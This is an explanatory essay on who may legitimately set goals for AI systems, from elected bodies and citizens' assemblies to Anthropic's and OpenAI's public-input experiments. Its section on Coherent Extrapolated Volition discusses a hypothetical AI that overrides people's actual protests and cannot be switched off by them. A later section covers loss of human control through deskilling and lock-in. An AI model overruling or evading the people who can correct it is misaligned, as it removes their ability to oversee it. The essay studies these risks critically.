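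A written constitution also leaves much undecided. According to Lazar, Claude's first one drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped, conflicted and were unranked, so the model did much of the interpreting itself. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that this problem is general, citing findings that when people or machines use principles to pick the better of two responses, the principles often conflict or favour neither. A parliament's text would have the same gaps. If it required "low unemployment without waste", whoever applied it would still have to pick a number.

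### Elected governments and expert bodies

An elected government does best on authorization and removability. It also has courts, public records and an opposition that wants to find its mistakes. Abiri argues that people are more likely to accept rules for AI from institutions that already represent them, such as legislatures. A new body would have to earn that acceptance.

But an election is a crude way to choose set points, because each party offers a complete set. Suppose two parties, A and B, propose different figures for emissions, policing and income, and voters support whichever party they agree with on most of the three:

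| Share of voters | Emissions | Policing | Income | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | A | B | B | B |
| **20%** | B | A | B | B |
| **20%** | B | B | A | B |
| **40%** | A | A | A | A |

A party can win 60% of the vote even though 60% of voters prefer its rival's figure on each of three set points. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. The winners have authority to govern, but they cannot claim that voters chose any of their figures. Separate votes on the most important set points would help, though voters might then choose targets that the country cannot meet together.

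Legislators can also set a few targets themselves and leave the rest to an expert body with a mandate, such as a central bank. Officials with fixed terms can resist ministers who want unemployment down before an election, whatever happens to prices afterwards. These officials can also spend years learning how the economy responds. The legislature has authorised them, and it can rewrite the mandate or refuse to reappoint them.

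Mandates leave trade-offs open, as the American central bank's two goals do. A legislature could avoid this by specifying every target, range and exception, but it would then have done the hardest part itself. Automation can make the experts' choices harder to see. Abiri cites research by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, which found that American agencies using automated tools sometimes failed to explain decisions comprehensibly, or in effect changed their rules by updating a model instead of consulting the public. A mandate justifies an expert body's decisions only as far as outsiders can tell which decisions it has made. Song Jian's group in China had no mandate from the parents whose family size it wanted to limit.

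### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen at random and gives them time to study evidence and hear from experts who disagree. Its members do not face re-election and own no shares in the company that sells the software. They can also consider one set point at a time, which voters in a general election cannot.

Abiri would use assemblies, public hearings and online consultations to draft a public constitution for AI. The law would require or strongly incentivize developers to train every frontier model (the most capable kind) in the jurisdiction on this constitution, whether the model serves a government or a private firm. He calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that training a model on a constitution works as well as developers claim.

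The main objection is that the people left out did not choose the members. In a country of ten million adults, an assembly of 100 drawn by lot gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a seat. A minority that makes up 2% of the population has about a 13% chance of having no member at all (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Organisers can reserve places for minorities, but they then have to decide which minorities count. They also choose the question and the experts. Voters cannot remove the members afterwards, because the assembly has already disbanded.

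An assembly is therefore better at drafting and advising than at ruling. Abiri's own conditions support this view. He wants credible representation, public proceedings, and an official body that must respond to the assembly's proposals by either adopting them or justifying any departure. If that body is elected, voters can punish it for ignoring an assembly without good reason. Researchers and developers have begun testing ways to consult the public.

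### Separate jurisdictions and individuals

If people disagree about how to live, a country could let each region or city choose its own goals. More people would then live under goals they had endorsed, and regions could learn from one another's mistakes. Abiri doubts that people around the world would recognise a single set of rules as theirs, so he suggests that developers start from rules written in one national or municipal forum and add local ones.

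Gabriel has three objections to leaving everything to separate societies. First, some local values are oppressive, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, decent societies with different values also come into conflict. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide up, much as the internet kept many of its original design principles everywhere despite governments' efforts to change it locally.

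The second objection is the most serious for set points, because neighbouring jurisdictions often regulate the same thing. Two countries that draw on one river are like the heater and the cooler, and the one with the bigger pumps will win unless they agree on a limit. Separate jurisdictions work better for setting school hours than for limiting emissions. They also protect dissenters only if those people can realistically move, which is often not the case for someone with a sick parent or a house they can't sell.

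By the same reasoning, individuals have the best claim to set goals for themselves. A person needs no mandate to choose her own diet or bedroom temperature. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. On that basis, an AI-managed order could leave many set points to individuals.

It could not leave them unemployment or emissions, which nobody can set for herself alone. A machine might instead collect everyone's preferences and add them up. Gabriel doubts that this would be fair, since some preferences are malicious, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want very little. Adding up can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose the country has money for one project, and its people fall into three equal groups:

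- The first group prefers jobs to lower emissions, and lower emissions to more patrols.
- The second prefers lower emissions to patrols, and patrols to jobs.
- The third prefers patrols to jobs, and jobs to lower emissions.

Two-thirds of the people then prefer jobs to lower emissions, two-thirds prefer lower emissions to patrols, and two-thirds prefer patrols to jobs. Whichever project wins, two-thirds would have preferred one of the others. If the country votes first between two projects and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the goal.

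### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having an AI system set the goals by working out what people would want on reflection. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wanted.

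Yudkowsky extended this from facts to character. His system would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He said it should be cautious when the prediction is uncertain ("spread"), when a person's wishes contradict one another ("muddle"), and when the result would be hard to explain to the person as he or she is now ("distance"). The system would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent something.

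Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building such rules in from the start. He wanted a process that could replace itself with something else, even a legislature, if people would prefer that on reflection.

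A serious argument for Yudkowsky's proposal is that it could avoid locking in today's moral mistakes. If people in 1800 had built machines to enforce their goals for ever, the machines might still be enforcing slavery. We may be making mistakes that will look as bad to our descendants, and most of the other claimants would write today's opinions into the software. The proposal also includes everybody alive and gives programmers no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming such a system. He would want them to distrust their present convictions and take the whole world's wishes into account, so he thought he should do the same.

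But a system that acted on extrapolated wishes could overrule people who were objecting at that moment. Yudkowsky saw the danger when a human does the overruling. He wrote that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow that person's deeper wishes while the person protests. He made an exception for the machine because people are bad at extrapolating others' wishes and too eager to run their lives. The exception therefore depends on the machine's greater skill, which does not give it the right to decide.

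Yudkowsky could reply that the authority would still come from Fred, since the system would do only what a wiser Fred would authorise. But doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted only because the patient cannot answer. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious adult who refuses, even if she is sure he would agree if he had her medical training.

As a source of authorization, Rawls's "veil of ignorance" has the same limit. It is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, and perhaps to benefit the worst-off most. That hypothetical choice is a good reason to adopt such principles, but nobody has actually agreed to them.

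People's wishes may also fail to agree even on reflection. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of the two main problems with the idea, along with the great difficulty of building the system. In a later clarification quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky answered that "coherent" was never meant to guarantee agreement, and that the system should act only where people's wishes agree and keep options open elsewhere. That is sensible for the distant future, but some amount will be emitted next year whatever the system does. If farmers and city-dwellers still disagree about 40 million tonnes after all possible reflection, a system that doesn't act leaves the amount to whoever can afford to burn the most fuel.

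The proposal still gives programmers power, because they have to define the extrapolation process and decide whose wishes it starts from, for instance whether infants count. Yudkowsky admitted this, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He preferred a collective process to one that granted each person's own wish, because people could later use a collective process to choose an individual one, but not the reverse.

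Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result before anyone started the system and could approve or reject it, but not amend it. He was unsure about the idea because a judge from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000. Once running, the system would shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it, but it would treat a protest by actual people only as evidence of those wishes. It would therefore fail the test of removability in the case where people most needed to remove it.

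A system with these abilities would be more acceptable as an adviser. If it could predict that most voters would support a lower emissions target after studying the issue for a year, it could tell them so, explain why, and let them vote. People would have to watch for manipulation, but they could ignore the advice. Yudkowsky himself expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their deeper wishes.

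### Which claimants the four views would accept

In the engineer's view, any client who is entitled to choose can set the goals, so an elected government or a body with a mandate fits best. The view includes no test of entitlement, so it needs something like the four tests above. An engineer should be wary of developers who set a society's goals, because they would be contractors writing their own specification. An extrapolating system would not count as a goal-setter in this view, because it would follow a rule that its programmers wrote, and they or their client would be responsible for that rule.

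Von Foerster and Pask would start with individuals choosing their own goals. For shared goals, they could accept an assembly, or layered self-government of the kind the Ostroms described, if the members said what they wanted and took responsibility for it. They would accept elected officials on the same terms. They would have to reject rule by an extrapolating system, however accurate, because it would set people's purposes for them and let everyone blame the calculation.

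Maturana and Yudkowsky both located goals in what people want, but Yudkowsky's extrapolated want is something an observer ascribes to a person after imagining her changed. Anyone who cited it against her protests would be using a claim of knowledge to demand obedience. Maturana would probably have preferred communities that people can leave, with temporary authorities. He could have accepted expert advice on how to reach a goal, but not experts' declarations of what society needs.

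The political critics would accept elected governments and assemblies, and experts with a mandate, if the people affected could get the measures changed. They have the strongest reasons to oppose rule by extrapolated wants, because it would depoliticize every political disagreement by turning it into a problem of prediction. Habermas would add that a machine cannot accept a norm on people's behalf. The critics would also distrust separate jurisdictions wherever a strong one could harm a weak one, for example by draining its river.

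Some of these disagreements are about facts. Yudkowsky's proposal is more promising if people who learn more about a subject come to agree about it, and researchers could test whether they do by recording people's opinions before and after months of study. They could also test how well an AI system predicts the changes by sealing its predictions before the participants start studying. Running several assemblies on the same question would show how much the answer depends on who is drawn. Auditors could find out whether legislators know which targets the systems they bought are pursuing, and surveys could show how many people could afford to leave a jurisdiction they disliked.

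Even perfect predictions would not show that a person's wiser self may overrule her. Voters and their critics would still have to argue about how far good results can make up for not having a vote, and how much a country's emissions target should reflect the interests of foreigners whose coast is flooding.

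## What happens when the public is asked to set an AI system's goals?

Two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each asked roughly a thousand people how their chatbots should behave. A chatbot is very different from a system that runs an economy, but someone has to set goals for both. These experiments show what happens when a developer invites the public to help set a chatbot's goals.

### How a goal gets into a model

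A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. At that stage it might continue a question about tax with an answer, a joke or more questions. Developers then train it to favour some responses over others, in roughly four steps:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Written principles** | Somebody writes down how the model should behave. | The developer's staff |
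| **Ratings** | People, or another AI model, compare responses and pick the better one. | The raters, following the developer's instructions |
| **Reward model** | A second model learns from the ratings to score any response. Training then pushes the first model towards high scores. | Engineers, who choose whose ratings to use and how to combine them |
| **Instructions at use** | A business or a user tells the finished model what to do. | The business or user, within the developer's limits |

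When people do the rating, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model does some of the rating by applying a written constitution.

The reward model has to turn disagreement into a single score. Many versions of RLHF draw on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, connect with social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences:

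share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 75 out of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, A's score ends up about 1.1 higher, which is roughly the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds. A model that always gives the highest-scoring response will then always give A, so the 25 people who preferred B never get it. Developers usually limit how far training can push a model, so it may still give B occasionally. The score reflects what particular raters wanted, even though it looks like a property of the response. Similarly, when Mr X called a painting obscene, von Foerster learned something about Mr X rather than the painting.

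### The reward model as a regulator

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a science of "agent cybernetics" for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. It describes the agent in RLHF as a first-order regulator because the agent acts on its surroundings, and the reward model as a second-order regulator because it uses the agent's past performance to change how the agent behaves.

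They conclude that an agent can improve only as far as its reward model is accurate. Researchers would therefore probably gain more by collecting better feedback for the reward model than by putting the same effort into a bigger agent.

This is good engineering advice, but the paper uses "second-order" in the engineer's sense even though it credits von Foerster. It also assumes that the reward model has a "true task objective" to match. That is true for a program that must pass a set of tests. But if raters disagree about whether a chatbot should write a political leaflet, the reward model has nothing to match until somebody decides whose ratings count. During training, the reward model works like a thermostat's dial, and the people who chose the raters and wrote their instructions set the goal.

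Goals can also weaken during use. Wang and colleagues warn that as an agent works through a long task, its original instructions become a small part of the text it is processing. After hundreds of edits to a program, an agent may concentrate on getting the latest piece to run and neglect what the user asked for.

### Who writes the principles

OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. The company's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to it between September 2025 and August 2026. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and staff from a range of departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote, though the company says many changes have come from public feedback.

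OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) begins by listing the company's three goals: to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. Any company would want the third, but a legislature writing rules for chatbots would have little reason to protect one firm's reputation.

The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Since September 2025, the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. A "developer" here is a business that builds a product on the model. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but users can change many lower-level defaults. For example, a user can usually get the chatbot to mock him, but not to help him make a bomb. Individuals can therefore set many goals for themselves within limits that OpenAI sets for everyone.

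OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It writes that training them to obey only instructions it thought good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. It also accepts that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs to make between values, which is close to Gabriel's reason for saying that skill gives no right to choose.

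OpenAI cannot avoid moral choices by writing rules. In one example from its Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should help and must not insist that the user first justify the business ethically. Some people would want the model to bring up lung cancer and others would call that preaching, so OpenAI had to pick one as the default.

Publishing the rule at least lets people object to it. The October 2025 version warned that the public text might leave out some details, so people may not see all the rules. It also said that the models in use did not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests that measure how well models follow it.

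### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried having members of the public write an AI system's principles. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not make the sample representative by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

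Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes per person.

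The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot could not report anything. This was a sensible technical judgement, but it meant that the public could not vote on a possible goal because of a limit on what the chatbot could do.

The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus":

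consensus score = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second

Suppose two-thirds of the participants are in the first group. If 95% of that group and 40% of the second group support a statement, about 77% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would get into the constitution.

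This process was stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests in calling it a kind of majority rule, because no statement could pass without at least 72.3% support in both groups. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If 20 wheelchair users in a group of 600 all oppose a statement about wheelchairs, they lower that group's support by only about 3 percentage points, so the statement could still pass.

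The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas. They based this cut-off on the length of Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, rather than on any theory of fairness. They thought training was more likely to work if the public constitution was about as long.

The researchers also rewrote the statements for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several of them merged similar statements by hand so that no idea counted twice, whereas Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times. Merging also meant that an idea almost everyone supported had no more weight than one with barely enough support to be included.

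### What difference the public made

The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible, including to disabled people. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, which helps isolate the effect of the principles. The models did about equally well on a test of language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

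People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful. For harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's table labels the same figures "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the difference is small either way.

The two models differed more clearly on some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. When asked whether murder should be legal, the public model was more likely to argue against it, while the other was more likely to decline to discuss it.

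The public model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 or 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, and impartiality makes a chatbot's answers less like the public's. A developer therefore can't judge whether a model follows people's wishes by measuring how closely it matches their opinions.

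The public influenced only part of the training, since both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings and the participants had no part in those. The researchers had no direct test of whether the models followed their constitutions, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Because the study compared only one model of each kind, some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

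The researchers were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. They measured polarization on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes for and against are equal. The median statement scored 0.25, the same as a statement that 80% support and 5% oppose. The researchers suggested that public participation in AI might transcend partisan divides.

People easily agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but they disagree more about what it should do when honesty is unkind. The study did not ask participants to rank conflicting principles, and it left those trade-offs to the model. Participants also saw no examples of how a chatbot might apply a principle, and they could not discuss the statements with one another. The researchers acknowledged all of these limits and did not claim that the result represented the will of the American public.

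### OpenAI's survey of 2025

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank chatbot responses and explain their choices. The participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests, with four responses to each. The requests were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response.

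The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same responses. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

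The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec captures people's preferences. The model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may sometimes have agreed with people because it had learned what people tend to like, even where the Spec was vague. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. A stricter test would have several people rank the responses using the Spec, then compare their rankings with the participants'.

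OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read the answers of a million people. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised them as their own.

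### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, put off others and rejected the rest. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not.

The adopted change concerned political persuasion. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, regardless of the topic, politician or party. The change mostly clarifies an existing OpenAI rule.

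Many participants also wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk that somebody would use it to target large numbers of voters individually. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company had already intended to allow but postponed, saying it needed more research and better safeguards.

In these examples, OpenAI accepted the clarification the public wanted but postponed or refused requests for the chatbot to do something new. OpenAI's notes for September 2025 mention several other improvements based on the survey, so three examples can't show how often this happened. The decisions may all have been wise. A participant who approves of one tailored leaflet isn't thinking about ten million of them, and the survey did not ask people to weigh erotica for adults against the safety of children.

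OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt public proposals about rules with higher authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. Limiting public influence is easy to defend for a rule about bombs, but in October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages the chatbot from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Whether a lonely adult may rely on a chatbot for company is a question about how to live, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

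### A follow-up in 2026

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published more of what the same participants had said in *CoVal*. Besides ranking responses, participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

Some of the criteria conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to explain the Islamic context. The full data set keeps conflicting criteria like these. A shorter version usually keeps four compatible, highly rated criteria per request, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

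To score a response against the full set, they gave each criterion it met this much credit:

credit = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it earns 5 × 2 = 10. Participants' own criteria were not shown to anyone else, so a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has only one rater and also earns 10 × 1 = 10. One enthusiast can thus count for as much as 16 people with a moderate preference. Arithmetic cannot determine whether this is fairer than the alternatives. A simple average would put the enthusiast's criterion ahead, 10 to 5, and multiplying the average by the number of raters would put the group's criterion ahead, 80 to 10.

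The researchers then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about three pairs in four. A crowd's average is easier to predict than one person's choice because people disagree.

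Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a tool for understanding those disagreements, and say that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI. The follow-up therefore made people's reasons much easier to inspect, but gave people no new way to change the Model Spec.

### Who decided what

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the questions?** | Researchers asked for principles and wrote the first 21 statements. Participants wrote most of the rest. | OpenAI chose the requests and the responses. | OpenAI reused its requests. Participants could add criteria. |
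| **Who was sampled?** | 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries | The same people, plus 297 new ones for the test |
| **Who translated the answers?** | Researchers, by hand | Researchers and a model | Models, with some human review |
| **Who could overrule the result?** | The researchers, when they selected and reworded statements, and Anthropic, which decided how to train its products | OpenAI's internal reviewers | OpenAI, which did not undertake to follow the criteria |

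Participants had the most control in the Anthropic experiment because they could put their own statements to a vote. In von Foerster and Pask's terms, they could say what they wanted without having to choose among purposes somebody else had proposed. OpenAI's participants could explain why they preferred a response, but only for situations the company had selected. However, OpenAI designed its survey to change a document that governs products in use, while the Anthropic study compared two models trained for research.

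### Why the developers keep the last word

OpenAI gives several reasons for reviewing the public's proposals itself. Some risks do not show up when people judge one conversation at a time. A rule may require the model to recognise a user's intentions more reliably than it can. Each change also has to fit with safety policies and other changes already under way. OpenAI adds that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours and their consequences in mind, so specialists from many departments need to check the text.

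These are good reasons for expert review, which a thousand survey participants are poorly placed to carry out. They also have little standing to bind everyone else, since nobody elected them. If they had voted to let chatbots write individually targeted propaganda, most people would probably be glad that someone could overrule them.

But none of this shows that OpenAI should be the one to reject changes. A public regulator could hear the same experts and publish its reasons, and a legislature could replace the regulator's members. OpenAI would still need to refuse changes that were illegal or that its engineers could not make. That veto would be narrower than its current one, because an internal review can also consider the company's reputation and product plans.

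OpenAI said the survey was partly meant to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. It worried that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy, because people would find it hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues wrote that they took seriously the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy. Asking people makes a process more inclusive, but it is weak on two of the four tests of legitimacy, authorization and removability. Participants could not require a developer to act on their answers or replace the people who interpreted them.

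### From advice to authority

The experiments are good evidence that public input is feasible. A thousand people can produce usable principles in a few minutes each, and a developer can train a model on those principles without making it noticeably less capable. The experiments are weaker evidence about the public's judgement, because participants had little time to learn about the subject and seldom had to choose between two things they valued.

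These exercises do not test the public's authority, which matters most when the public and the developer disagree. Someone whose advice is always taken may have no power if she only recommends what the other side already wants. To test authority, a developer would have to promise in advance to adopt the result, within published limits, and then face a result it disliked. Suppose participants decided that a chatbot should tell paying customers whenever the free version would serve them as well. That would cost the developer money without endangering anyone, so it could not cite safety as a reason to refuse.

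The arrangements for consulting the public would also have to change. An independent body could choose the questions and recruit the sample. Participants could check the reworded principles before training began, and return later to judge whether the model followed them. The developer could appeal against a principle, but someone else would decide the appeal. For the result to bind people who were not in the sample, a legislature would have to authorise the process and be able to amend or end it.

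## Could the goals still be changed once AI systems do the regulating?

A legislature can keep the legal right to change an AI system's goals but lose the ability to exercise that right. Removability, the last of the four tests of legitimacy, is therefore partly a practical matter. After AI systems had run most of an economy for twenty years, people might no longer know how to choose a different target, or no longer want one.

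### Control as setting and resetting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This definition starts from what people want to do, whereas writers on AI often use "loss of control" to mean that people fail to restrain an AI system. Under the paper's definition, someone who plans to win the lottery is not in control because the plan is unreliable, and humanity doesn't control the sunrise because the sun would rise whatever anyone did.

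Control also requires the ability to reset goals. In one example, a tourist driving to the airport meets heavy traffic. She can take another road, book a later flight, or give up the trip if there is a dangerous storm at her destination. Each change to a lower-level goal protects a higher one, such as having a holiday or staying alive. If she keeps to the original route, she may miss the flight and lose the holiday.

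Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to somebody in particular, at a particular level. A delivery company can control when parcels arrive without controlling how its drivers take corners, and ministers can control unemployment while citizens have no control over the ministers. A dictator can also be fully in control, because the definition doesn't require the goals to be good.

Suppose a government sets a new unemployment target every January, and an AI system meets it by December. The ministers long ago dismissed the economists who could check the system's forecasts. They choose the target from a list generated by the system, which offers 4%, 5% or 6%. The list omits 3% because the designers never gave the system the option of large-scale public hiring. The ministers seem to satisfy the definition, since they set attainable goals and the goals are met.

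Chin and colleagues have a reply, because they treat choosing a target as a decision that needs accurate information of its own. The ministers control unemployment within the list, but they may have lost control of a higher goal, such as a job for everyone who wants one. This is a good reply, but it makes control much harder to verify, because a government can't show that it is in control just by meeting its targets. It also needs a way to find out about targets that never reached the list.

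### How a goal becomes fixed without anyone deciding to fix it

A goal can remain in force after every body with the authority to change it is gone. It can also be hard to change while those bodies still exist. Suppose ten regions adopt a joint emissions target under a treaty that requires all ten to agree to any change. If each region is 80% likely to support a given change, independently of the others, the chance that all ten will is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Chin and colleagues point out that no defined body has authority over humanity as a whole, though governments did agree to ban the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

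Officials may also keep the authority but lose the knowledge they need to use it. In trials that Chin and colleagues cite, researchers gave people an AI assistant for fraction problems, then withdrew it without warning. Those people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. This is weak evidence about a finance ministry, but a ministry that lost its skills in this way might not discover the loss until it tried to work without the system.

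*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) explains why people might stop checking. It adapts a formula by the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how early choices of technology become permanent:

payoff = quality of the result ÷ effort + benefit of doing what others do

Suppose an official who checks every recommendation gets results of quality 0.95 for an effort of 1, a quality-to-effort ratio of 0.95. A colleague who accepts them all unchecked gets 0.80 for an effort of 0.4, a ratio of 2. If undetected errors accumulate and quality falls to 0.60, the colleague's ratio is still 1.5. By this measure, accepting everything remains the better choice for each official even as the whole ministry's work gets worse. Managers can change this by requiring checks and giving officials time for them.

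*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049, takes the decline further. Economists who could forecast distant risks leave institutions that keep interrupting them with urgent business. Once skill falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would have to compete for investment with highly capable AI systems, and the paper argues that rational institutions would not fund it. This is speculation, and governments do maintain statistical offices and flood defences whose benefits come slowly. To stay able to regulate without AI, they would have to treat that ability as a similar long-term investment.

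Cost can keep a goal in place even when officials know of a better one. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as a past choice that puts alternatives out of reach, and attributes it partly to expensive, long-lived infrastructure. Changing a setting costs nothing, but some systems can work towards only the goal their builders had in mind, so changing the goal means replacing the system. Suppose a replacement costs £2 billion and a better goal is worth £300 million a year. The change pays for itself in under seven years. A government that counts only the next five years of benefits, £1.5 billion, would keep the old system, and so would any successor that looks no further ahead.

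People can sometimes take back work they have given to AI systems. In 2024 the financial technology company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it cut back on hiring. Service got worse in unusual cases, its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far, and it began to recruit people again. Klarna could still find people to hire, but a country whose last trained officials had retired fifteen years earlier might not. Chin and colleagues therefore recommend giving AI systems responsibility gradually and keeping a fallback, so that an organisation can demote or "fire" a system much as it would an employee.

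### When people come to want what they get

A goal is also safe from challenge if people stop wanting anything else. Suppose the people in a room want 24 °C, the thermostat holds it at 20 °C, and in each period their wants move half of the remaining way towards the actual temperature:

new want = old want − 0.5 × (old want − 20)

| Period | Temperature people want | Temperature of the room | Measured dissatisfaction |
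|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 24 °C | 20 °C | 4 |
| **1** | 22 °C | 20 °C | 2 |
| **2** | 21 °C | 20 °C | 1 |
| **3** | 20.5 °C | 20 °C | 0.5 |

Dissatisfaction, measured here as the gap between the two temperatures, has fallen by seven-eighths, although the room never got any warmer. An official who saw only the last column could not tell whether a learning thermostat had instead warmed the room to suit its occupants.

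If the thermostat and the people both adjust, the slower one has more influence on where they end up. If each closes half the gap in every period, they meet at 22 °C. If the thermostat closes a tenth of the gap while the people still close half, they meet at about 20.7 °C. A designer who makes a regulator slow to respond may therefore be choosing its goal.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed such wants, known as adaptive preferences, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from learning, in which people change their minds because they have tried the alternatives. Giving the room's occupants control of the dial for a month could test which has happened. If they go back to 24 °C, they had probably resigned themselves to 20 °C. If they try both and choose 20 °C, their preference deserves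 more weight.

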